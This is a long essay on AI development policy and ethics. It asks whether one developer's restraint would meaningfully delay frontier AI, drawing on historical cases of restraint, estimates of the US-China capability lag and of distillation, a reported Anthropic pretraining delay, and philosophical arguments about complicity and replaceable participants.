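In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. His officials knew little about the Soviet programme and did not assume Moscow would follow. They judged that the United States didn't need such weapons, because they were unpredictable in battle and American nuclear weapons already deterred attack. They also thought an American programme might show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

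The United States destroyed its stocks of biological weapons and in 1972 signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or keeping them. The Soviet Union signed as well, then secretly expanded its own programme. From about 1974 much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Yeltsin did not admit what had happened until 1992. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, gives the fullest account.

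Of the five cases, this one most clearly shows one side holding back while its rival did not. The treaty had no inspections, and many Soviet officials apparently believed that the Americans were cheating too. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, cites the Soviet programme as its best example of a government secretly doing what most people consider unethical.

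However, the United States doesn't seem to have suffered for its restraint. It could deter a biological attack without biological weapons, and a larger American stockpile would not have protected anyone in Sverdlovsk. The renunciation also made the treaty possible, and most countries have never been caught breaking it. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the treaty, because many governments may not have wanted the weapons anyway. The case offers little reassurance to a party that would be defenceless without the technology, because that party has much more to fear from a rival that cheats.

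### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to another's. Some worried that a laboratory bacterium carrying genes for a toxin or from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments until they had assessed the hazards. Several signatories were among the scientists best placed to do those experiments first.

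Berg later recalled that everyone observed the pause, though some scientists grumbled that the risks were exaggerated. It lasted about seven months. In February 1975, around 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that required stronger precautions for riskier experiments and still ruled out the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health turned these rules into formal guidelines in 1976.

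The pause fit the sequencing argument because precautions came before the experiments. Some of those precautions had to be invented. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, bred a strain of *E. coli* that could hardly survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would matter less.

The rules also delayed some laboratories and changed how the technology developed. In 1978 several teams were competing to make human insulin in bacteria. Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard wanted to use natural human genes and had to work at a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England. Scientists working with the new company Genentech assembled the gene chemically instead, which the guidelines allowed under ordinary conditions, and finished first. Human insulin made in bacteria still reached patients within a decade of the pause.

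Restraint was unusually easy here. The researchers mostly knew one another, depended on the same few public funders and wanted to publish their results, so a secret violation would have gained them little. Few companies yet stood to lose money. The experiments also proved much safer than feared, and the authorities relaxed the rules within a few years. The case shows that scientists can agree to wait, but not that waiting averted a disaster.

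### Mirror-image bacteria

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody can make one, but chemists have made mirror-image proteins, partly because the body breaks them down slowly, which is useful in medicines.

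In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that a mirror bacterium might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and that the viruses and other organisms that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not affect it. It could then spread widely and cause lethal infections. They urged researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for such work, unless compelling evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe. One of the 38, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

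The authors thought the ability to build a mirror cell was at least a decade away, so it's no surprise that nobody can do it in 2026. The call remains largely voluntary, and no treaty backs it. Scientists have since disagreed about where to stop. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the machine in a cell that builds proteins, could make useful drugs but would also be a large step towards a complete mirror cell.

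Of the five cases, this is the closest to the ideal version of the sequencing argument, because scientists identified the danger by reasoning long before anyone could build the technology. Restraint has required little sacrifice so far. There is no industry to close and no known rival near success, and researchers can pursue most of the medical benefits without making a living cell. Restraint will be harder if the remaining steps become cheap enough for a single laboratory to complete them.

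### Technologies that people left alone

Five cases chosen for their fame are a poor sample. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for technologies that people had strong incentives to pursue but resisted because of the harm they might do to others. He studied three in detail. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts rough figures on the value that people gave up:

| Technology | Estimated value given up | What held it back |
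|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to cool the planet | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition from scientists and environmental groups |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition that became national, and accidents |
| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in total | Ethics boards and medical norms |

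The estimates are very rough, but even a tenth of these amounts would be a strong incentive. AI Impacts accepts that the main reason to question whether anyone really resisted a temptation worth trillions is that it's unclear who would have received the money. A country that cools the planet benefits every other country too, and a drug company that sells vaccines a month earlier doesn't collect the value of the lives it saves. AI companies, in contrast, can charge for what they build.

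Regulators play a large part in these cases, and they lean towards refusal because people blame them for approvals that go wrong but rarely credit them for useful ones. Restricting the use of a technology can also hold back its development. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation and public opposition slowed construction from about 1970. Companies then had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely.

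Norms can be fragile, though, and one respected person was enough to end the norm against geoengineering research. Climate scientists had avoided the subject for decades until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. The number of papers on it increased more than twentyfold within two years, but the technology itself remains unused.

The sample can't show how often restraint succeeds. AI Impacts' *Resisted technological temptations project* page reports that the researchers were looking for successes, and that they found cases by brainstorming, asking other people and searching for relevant writing. A fair estimate would need a list of technologies that people once considered dangerous and tempting, drawn up before anyone knew how each would turn out.

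The evidence for inevitability has the opposite bias. The printing press and the atomic bomb are famous, but a weapon that a government quietly decided not to develop may leave hardly any trace. People may also assume in hindsight that any technology that was given up can't have been worth much. Nielsen thinks public opposition held back some nuclear technologies, and he anticipates the reply that they never had large commercial potential. But commercial potential depends partly on public opinion and regulation, so the claim of inevitability can't be tested if it excludes every technology they have made unprofitable.

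Nielsen's broader point, that an imperfect ban can still delay a technology, fits most of this evidence. He also gives the example of ASML, a Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. Since 2018 the US government has pressed it to restrict sales to China, though there is no taboo or ban on the technology itself. Nielsen doesn't doubt that someone could reproduce the machines, but he thinks it might take well over a decade.

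### How much AI resembles these cases

Whether restraint lasts seems to depend most on how many parties could build the technology, how much money they could make from it, and whether outsiders would notice if one of them built it anyway.

| Technology | Who could build it | Commercial demand | Could outsiders notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1942–45 | A few states | None | Barely; the Allies misjudged Germany for years |
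| Hydrogen bomb, 1949 | Two states | None | Yes, once a rival tested it |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Many states | None | No |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Many laboratories | Small at first | Mostly, through publications |
| Mirror bacteria, 2026 | Nobody yet | Small | Partly, through publications and funding |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | A few companies | Very large | Partly, through large computing facilities |

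Commercial demand for AI is large, whereas it was small or absent in all five cases, and this is the best reason to expect restraint to be harder with AI. Restraint is easier with AI than with recombinant DNA or biological weapons in one respect, because there are few frontier developers and they need enormous facilities. But AI Impacts points out that an inspector can recognise a nuclear power plant early in its construction, while a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine.

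Partial restraint may also achieve less with AI than with nuclear power. A country that builds half as many nuclear plants has roughly half as much waste, but if one AI system could cause a global catastrophe, halving the number of such systems might reduce the danger by much less than half. Delay would still help if safety researchers could use the time, but a ban that only kept the technology rare would not be enough.

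The wartime effort to build the atomic bomb resembles AI development most closely in how people reasoned about their rivals. Scientists on each side had to guess how far the other had got, and both guessed badly. An AI developer who says that someone else would build the same system next month is making a similar estimate, usually with better information than the Allies had about Germany, but also with a commercial interest in the answer.

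## How much would one AI developer's restraint change today?

The counterfactual delay is how much later a capability would first exist anywhere if one developer held back. It depends on the developer's lead over its rivals, how much they learn from its work, and how much its releases spur them to spend more.

### Why the delay can be longer than the lead

Suppose the leading company would reach some capability in 12 months and its closest follower in 18. If the leader stops today and the follower carries on as before, the world gets the capability six months later. But the follower may owe some of its speed to the leader. It may train its models on the leader's answers, copy methods that the leader has shown to work, and raise money by promising to catch up. In that case

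delay = lead + months saved by learning + months saved by extra spending

| What happens to the follower when the leader stops | Month it gets there | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 18 | 6 months |
| It can no longer save 5 months by learning from the leader | 23 | 11 months |
| It also raises less money, which costs it 2 months | 25 | 13 months |
| It had nothing to learn, and gains 3 months by taking over the leader's customers and staff | 15 | 3 months |

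A temporary pause is different because the leader still develops the capability eventually. If a company with a ten-week lead pauses for six weeks, the capability arrives about six weeks later. If its lead is only two weeks, the same pause delays the capability by about two weeks, because a competitor then develops it first. A pause by a company that would not have been first causes no delay.

The effect on spending is the hardest of the three to measure. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* quotes one source's guess that the Chinese company DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT in 2022, which would be a large effect. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which laboratories see from another's breakthrough what is possible and work hard to repeat it. Academics came close to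 reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories likewise followed OpenAI after it released o1, the first reasoning model.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Anthropic's releases therefore probably bring some capabilities forward by more than the company's lead over its nearest competitor.

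### How far behind are the followers?

The answer depends on which models and tests researchers compare. Epoch AI compares the general capability of Chinese and US models by their release dates. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports Epoch's May 2026 estimate for open models, which anyone can download. NDTV reports a July estimate for cyber tasks by the UK's AI Security Institute. *China is having another AI moment*, an Economist article in Hindustan Times, describes an analysis by Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, who separated tests with published questions from tests with secret ones.

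| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average | Chinese and US models | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models | About 4 months |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Leading open models and closed frontier models, on cyber tasks | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 |
| Tveit Ihle, by June 2026 | Chinese and US models, public tests | 4–6 months |
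| Tveit Ihle, by June 2026 | Chinese and US models, private tests | 8–10 months |

Averaging these figures would make little sense. The cyber estimate is more useful to someone worried about cyberattacks, while someone worried about AI that can do research needs a broader measure. Tveit Ihle suspects that Chinese developers train for the public tests, perhaps unintentionally, so the lags measured on private tests are probably more accurate.

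The estimates also give only the age of the US models that the best Chinese models now match. Chinese developers may need longer than that to match today's best US model if US progress is speeding up or Chinese companies are running short of chips. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the gap could grow to nine months.

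The lag between the leading US companies is much shorter than the lag between countries. Amodei thinks it is rarely more than a few months. If only one company holds back, the lag between companies matters more.

### What Chinese developers gain from American work

In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, published an analysis of what would happen to Chinese AI if the US slowed down. It estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow US work. It calls following US work "drafting", after cyclists who save effort by riding close behind someone else.

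The best-known form of drafting is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. Followers can also read about promising techniques, wait for specialised training data to get cheaper, or steal a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

The estimate starts with Epoch AI's average lag of seven months. The figure without drafting comes largely from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which estimates that the top US developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, that should give the US a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation recovers about six and a half of those months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares the effect of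 distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

Every step is open to doubt. Chips that serve customers don't train models, and US companies have many more customers, so the sixteenfold ratio may overstate the difference in chips used for training. Evidence on distillation is scarce and comes partly from DeepSeek's experiments with small models. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes one experiment in which training a small model on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model raised its score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. This doesn't show how much a company's best model would gain from a rival's answers.

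ChinaTalk also adds two months to the US lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. This adjustment would bring the lag to about nine months, or over 15 without drafting, so the headline figures seem to exclude it.

The biggest uncertainty is whether something other than copying explains why Chinese models do better than expected from their computing power. Chinese engineers might use chips more efficiently, and AI Under Heaven says they lead the world in efficiency research. If so, they would keep much of their speed after US developers stopped. ChinaTalk doubts this, since companies with more chips can run more experiments and should find these improvements sooner. It also notes that Chinese discoveries help US companies too. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft gives some support to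 ChinaTalk's figure with a separate estimate. He thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, though from only three to six months.

### Followers under pressure

Recent events provide a partial test. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Reuters then reported that Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, GLM-5.5 (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). One source attributed the delay partly to better defences against distillation. Another said the defences had also slowed Moonshot, which has told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model improved because of original design changes.

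All the sources are anonymous, and new chip rules make it harder to tell what caused the slowdown. Since 19 November the US government has required licences for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to this computing power. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the loss of distillation to slow interim releases first, and the loss of computing power to mainly affect the next generation.

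One of Reuters' sources said Moonshot responded to Anthropic's and OpenAI's defences by distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. If that is true, Chinese developers depend on the US industry as a whole, and no single company can slow them much by withdrawing its own models.

The defences also affect both parts of the estimated delay from a US halt. If they work, the US lead grows, but Chinese developers save fewer months by learning from US companies, so they have less to lose when those companies slow down. The total delay may therefore hardly change.

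### Two ways for the US to slow down

ChinaTalk expects that limits on US developers' computing power or methods, such as a limit on using AI to automate AI research, would erase a chunk of the US lead but probably not all of it. This is because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing power that the last one took. If a sixteenfold advantage in computing power, or four doublings, gives a lead of 13 months, each doubling gives about three. US developers who gave up half their computing power would then lose about three months of their lead. Those who gave up three-quarters would lose six and a half months, the entire measured lead, although Chinese developers would also slow down if there were less new US work to follow.

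In ChinaTalk's other scenario, US developers keep building but hold each new model back longer for testing. Capabilities inside the companies grow as fast as before, so this isn't pacing. ChinaTalk reasons that if US developers hold their models for an extra six months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the true gap would probably stay the same but might widen.

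The gap the public sees could still shrink. Suppose a six-month hold sets Chinese developers back by only three months, because they make the rest of their progress independently. The gap between what the two sides have built would grow from 6.5 months to 9.5, but the gap between their released models would fall to 3.5.

Voters and politicians might see only the smaller number. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead the US would need to slow down, and getting no clear answer. Qian thinks the fear of losing to China has more to do with perceived threats than with measured capability. For example, people point to China's plentiful electricity, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips that Chinese companies lack.

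ChinaTalk concludes that the US could probably regulate AI without an agreement with China. That seems reasonable for a modest slowdown, but ChinaTalk's estimates are too rough to show how large a slowdown would be safe.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic disclosed on 26 October 2026, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, that it had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic capabilities from huge amounts of data. Anthropic postponed the start of a training run rather than interrupting one, although Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) called the delay a pause in training.

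Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next frontier Claude model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei explained the decision on 30 November. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He would extend it if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from capability teams to alignment projects.

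Much of Anthropic's other work continued. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and kept selling its existing models. It could also keep improving them through post-training, the later stage that refines a model's performance on particular tasks. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training will account for 55% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing power by late 2026, and pretraining for 7%. Delaying pretraining therefore leaves most of a developer's computing power free for other work, although the next generation of models still needs a new base model.

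Rivals kept working too. OpenAI, which had paused some of its own training earlier in the year, published a statement on 30 November saying it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. It asked other frontier developers to commit to the same, but set no threshold or timeline. Z.AI released GLM-5.4 in late November, and Moonshot looked for computing power in Europe. None of this was clearly a response to Anthropic's delay, but six weeks is too short to expect one.

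The blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Its author still believes Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But a reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might just be between training runs and doing post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay. That is plausible if the company lied outright, but less so if the schedule was always flexible. Evaluators working inside the company could check future delays if they saw the plans in advance, and Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

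Even with a verified date, six weeks is only the most that the new capabilities could be delayed worldwide. Suppose there was an even chance that a rival would have reached them first, and that otherwise Anthropic's lead was equally likely to be any length up to 12 weeks. The expected delay would then be 4.5 weeks if Anthropic was ahead, and 2.25 weeks overall. Anthropic might also make up some of that time later.

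A two-week delay may matter more than it seems. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, spent part of the autumn inside Anthropic and estimated that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before. If so, a week's delay would hold back about twice as much progress as it used to. Better security also makes it harder for rivals to steal the model, which could delay them for longer than the six weeks. The new model's protections will be in place before training begins, so precaution will come before capability for that model whatever other companies do.

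### One company, all US companies, one researcher

One company can probably delay frontier capabilities by a few weeks or months if it is in the lead, and by almost nothing if it isn't. The delay could be longer if the company had made a discovery that nobody else was close to. Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos gives a rough idea of the limit. It held the model back from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so.

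Stopping for much longer would be expensive. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from models less than six months old, so after a year's halt it would probably have lost many of its customers to rivals and have no lead left to give up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow frontier development on its own. The six-week delay is a small exception to this.

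**All US companies together** could delay the frontier much more than one company could, because their closest competitors would then be Chinese. By most of the estimates above, a six-month slowdown would delay the frontier by about six months. If the four-month lag for open models is the right figure and Chinese developers don't depend on US work at all, the delay would be four months.

If US companies stopped completely, ChinaTalk's figures imply a delay of about 13 to 14 months for capabilities well beyond today's. The delay would be shorter for capabilities closer to today's, because Chinese developers could still learn from existing US models. It would stop growing if Chinese developers then advanced at the usual rate. But 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, so the US government could lengthen the delay by also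 cutting off chips.

A delay of about a year is close to the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk, but it would help little with the 25-year sequences of theoretical work in Soares's model.

**An individual researcher** usually has a tiny effect on the pace of AI progress. Suppose one of 500 equally productive capability researchers leaves and the company doesn't replace them. If progress slows in proportion, a year's work takes about 18 hours longer. The effect on the world is smaller if the company isn't leading or hires someone else. It is larger for the rare person with an idea that others would have taken years to find. A researcher who leaves for a rival may speed up the field by spreading ideas, and Epoch AI lists moves between laboratories among the ways this happens.

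Researchers may have more influence over how companies behave. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says once a few have done this, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He offers no figures, and the story makes his company look good, but the mechanism is believable because AI companies compete hard for a small number of people.

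## If others would do it anyway, can taking part still be wrong?

Suppose the estimates of delay are all too high, and the same AI systems would appear on the same day and do the same harm even if one developer held back. AI development would then be a no-difference case, in which the same harm would occur whether or not a given person took part. That doesn't seem to excuse taking part, because the same reasoning would excuse a hired killer whose client would otherwise have hired someone else, and few people would accept that.

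### George and the chemical weapons laboratory

The best-known case comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). In it, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work, partly because of poor health. His wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older chemist replies that the research will go on regardless, and that the next candidate would pursue it with much more zeal.

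Utilitarians judge an act by its total consequences, so they would tell George to take the job. His family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thinks this is the wrong answer. George has built his life partly around his convictions, and a utilitarian treats them as a source of discomfort to weigh against the wages. Williams argues that nobody can reasonably expect George to drop a deep conviction whenever other people's plans change which choice has the best consequences. That demand would cut him off from the convictions behind his actions, which Williams calls an attack on his integrity.

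Williams accepts that it may sometimes be right to take part in a wrong that would happen anyway. In his companion case, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free the other nineteen if a visitor, Jim, shoots one. Williams supposes that Jim should probably shoot, and objects only that utilitarians make the decision look easy. He also doesn't claim that George's refusal would do the world any good.

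His argument also depends on what George already believes. A chemist who had never thought about chemical weapons would have no conviction to betray. On his argument, an AI researcher who thinks the work is reckless has a strong reason to refuse it, while a colleague who has never worried about it has none, even though their work would be equally dangerous. Integrity can therefore explain why some people should refuse the work, but not what is wrong with the work itself.

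### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Jonathan Glover's 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Polish translation: Glover, 2003) starts with a scientist much like George. Glover sees that the scientist's excuse would also justify torturing prisoners for the police or running a gas chamber, since somebody will always be willing to do these things. But he thinks the excuse is very hard to refute, especially for people who judge acts by their consequences.

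Glover distinguishes the excuse that others would do it anyway from the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a fraction of it, which he calls the principle of divisibility. The principle doesn't apply to voting, because a candidate either wins or loses, and a vote that doesn't change the winner contributes no fraction of a victory.

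The arrival date of a dangerous technology is more like the beans than the election, because it can shift by small amounts. A researcher who brings it forward by a few hours has had a small effect, even though people often describe an effect that small as making "no difference". Glover's principle is a reply to that mistake, but not to a scientist whose replacement would do exactly the same work.

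Some people would ask that scientist, "What if everyone did that?" Glover doesn't think this helps. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he points out that the answer depends on how we describe "that". It would be terrible if every scientist worked on chemical weapons. But the fair test is to imagine scientists accepting such jobs whenever an equally good candidate would otherwise take them, and in that case nothing would change. Following a version of the test that ignores what other people will really do can be disastrous. A country might disarm alone, for example, and leave itself open to destruction. J. J. C. Smart, Williams's co-author, similarly accuses people of "rule worship" if they follow a generally useful rule when they know that breaking it would do more good.

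Glover isn't persuaded by an appeal to fairness either. If one of eight people pushing a car uphill stops, the other seven have to push harder, but if one person stays at home on election day, nobody else finds it harder to vote. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) replies that unfairness may be bad even when it doesn't add to anyone's burden.

Glover finds side effects a much more promising reply. A scientist who turns down the job could spend those years on something useful, which the rival candidate might not have done. Refusing on principle also makes weapons work slightly less respectable among colleagues who know the refuser, and lets the refuser campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job intending to work slowly has to deceive an employer for years, and may start lying outside work too. Glover also describes spirals, in which each person's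 choice affects the next person's. When people start to abandon a currency, for example, confidence falls and more people abandon it.

But side effects don't always count against taking the job. Glover imagines a scientist with a large family to support, little influence over colleagues and almost no chance of other work. He thinks the scientist should take the job if the side effects really do favour it. He rejects what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist who said that lies might come into the world, but not through him. Glover thinks that someone who refuses to do something bad, when other people suffer as a result, gives too much weight to their own virtue. We might admire Jim if he simply couldn't bring himself to shoot, but we would think less of him if he cited an article by Bernard Williams and said he meant to preserve his integrity, even though nineteen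 people he could have saved would die.

This criticism works only when refusing makes things worse for other people. The nineteen captives would die if Jim refused, and George's refusal would speed up the weapons research. If a replacement would do the same work at the same pace, other people lose nothing when someone refuses, so caring about clean hands is no longer selfish. A consequentialist would then say that taking part and refusing are equally good, apart from the effects on the person choosing, so even a weak moral reason against taking part could matter.

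Glover ends by suggesting that where the excuse is valid, it may be better not to publicise this. He is partly joking, but people do tend to apply such arguments too generously to themselves, and people whom an industry pays well have an especially strong incentive to do so.

### Two fatal shots

In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (Parfit, 1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines two gunmen who independently shoot the same person at the same moment, when either shot alone would have been fatal. If an act harms someone only when they would otherwise have been better off, neither gunman harmed the victim, because the victim would have died anyway. Parfit thought this conclusion was plainly mistaken.

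His solution was that an act may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if that act alone harms nobody. He defined the group that together causes the harm as the smallest group of people who would have spared the victim by all acting differently. The word "smallest" excludes bystanders such as Fred Astaire, whose conduct was irrelevant even though the victim would also have lived if Astaire and both gunmen had acted differently.

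Suppose three companies are building AI systems, any one of which would cause the same catastrophe. No company can prevent it by stopping alone, but the three could prevent it by all stopping. By Parfit's principle, each company may therefore be acting wrongly because it belongs to the group, even though it can truthfully say that its own work made no difference.

The principle fits rival companies better than it fits George, because all three companies build the technology, just as both gunmen fire. But if George takes the laboratory job, his zealous rival never does the research. We could include the rival in the group that causes the harm only by treating his willingness as though he had acted on it. An engineer whose company could replace her within a week is in the same position as George.

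Parfit himself became the principle's most important critic. In *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), a draft that he described as very rough, he wrote that the mistake had been his and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what we do together. He reached this view partly by thinking about a problem from the philosopher Donald Regan, in which two people do best if they both switch to a better plan, but do badly if only one of them switches. Describing the choice as stopping or carrying on makes it easy to compare with the gunmen:

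| Case | Both carry on | Only one stops | Both stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two gunmen | The victim dies | The victim dies | The victim lives |
| Regan's problem | Second-best outcome | Bad outcome | Best outcome |

A developer who says "my restraint makes no difference" is describing the gunmen's situation, while one who says "restraint makes matters worse" is describing Regan's. Parfit argues that in both cases the other person's action is part of the circumstances in which I choose. If you are going to carry on, I can't improve the outcome by stopping. We may therefore act wrongly together even though each of us acts rightly, just as a group can be strong even though each of its members is weak. Even if the claim about the group is true, neither person can use it to decide what to do.

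This need not excuse the gunmen, because Parfit also distinguishes what would be right if we knew all the facts from what is right given what we have reason to believe. He thinks we should decide, and blame people, on the second basis, which means multiplying each possible effect by its probability. For example, a rescue attempt with a 50% chance of saving twenty people and a 20% chance of killing five others saves a net nine lives on average. A gunman can't be sure that the other will hit the target. If there is a 10% chance that the other man misses, firing makes the victim's death 10 percentage points more likely, which is enough to make it wrong. This explanation doesn't need a principle about groups. But it gets weaker as the gunman becomes more certain of his partner's aim, and it wouldn't apply to a developer who was completely sure that its rivals would build the technology anyway.

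People who aren't consequentialists can explain this more simply by saying that each gunman wronged the victim by shooting him, but they must then explain how an act can wrong someone without leaving them worse off. Many people would answer that we have a duty not to shoot each other, not merely a duty to avoid making things worse. The same reasoning applies directly to a company whose own system kills people. If a rival's system fails first, the other companies have killed nobody, though they may have taken the same gamble with other people's lives.

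### Joining a wrong

In *Complicity* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people who intentionally take part in a wrong are accountable for it, however much or little they contribute. He discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that the city would have burned without any one of them. Kutz argues that each airman was still accountable for what they did together, because each intended to do his part in it.

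This matches how most people think about crime. A getaway driver is responsible for a robbery even if the gang could easily have hired another driver. It also covers replaceable employees, a case Parfit's principle handles poorly. If George takes the job, he joins the laboratory and helps it do its work, no matter who else applied.

The hardest objection for Kutz is that accountability doesn't tell people what to do. It can explain why the victims may resent the driver and demand compensation, but if the robbery would have gone ahead in the same way, the driver's refusal would not have helped them. Jim would become complicit in an execution by shooting one captive, but the other nineteen would be glad he did. A defender of Kutz can reply that complicity is one reason against taking part and that saving nineteen lives outweighs it. That seems right, but it means complicity can't settle a hard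 case on its own.

With AI, it is also unclear what shared project people have joined. The crews over Dresden meant to bomb the city, while an engineer at an AI company means to build a useful model and hopes that nobody gets hurt. Rival companies aren't carrying out a joint plan either, since each would like the others to give up. Kutz allows for a weaker kind of accountability when people cause harm through separate acts, such as driving cars that pollute the same air, and competing developers are closer to those drivers than to the airmen.

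A charge of complicity is much more convincing when the wrong is part of the plan. Suppose a company decides to release a model that has failed its own safety tests. An engineer who knows this and helps with the release is intentionally taking part in a reckless act, even if they hope it goes well. A colleague who works on the same model without knowing about the failed tests is not intentionally taking part in a reckless act.

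### When similar people decide alike

All these arguments treat other people's choices as fixed. But suppose several developers have similar training, see similar evidence and face similar incentives. If one decides to carry on because the others will, the others are probably doing so for the same reason. If the same kind of thinking had led the first developer to stop, it might well have led the others to stop too. The first developer's choice is therefore evidence about what the others will choose.

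In a stronger version of the argument, agents who reason in exactly the same way don't really make separate decisions. Two identical calculators given the same sum will show the same answer, so asking what one would show means asking what both would show. In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that fully rational players of a cooperation game should reason this way and cooperate. He called this reasoning superrationality.

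Suppose there is a 10% risk of catastrophe unless all four leading companies stop. One company thinks there is normally a 1% chance that the other three will stop, but a 6% chance if it decides to stop. It will calculate that stopping lowers the risk by 0.6 percentage points if it takes this connection between the decisions into account, but by only 0.1 percentage points if it ignores the connection.

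Many philosophers object that a choice can be evidence of an outcome without influencing it. People who visit the doctor are more likely to be ill, but staying at home won't make anyone healthier. Similarly, a company's decision tonight can't change what a rival secretly decided this afternoon. If the rival is going to carry on, a company that stops merely gives up the benefits of taking part. Philosophers still disagree about whether this objection defeats the argument.

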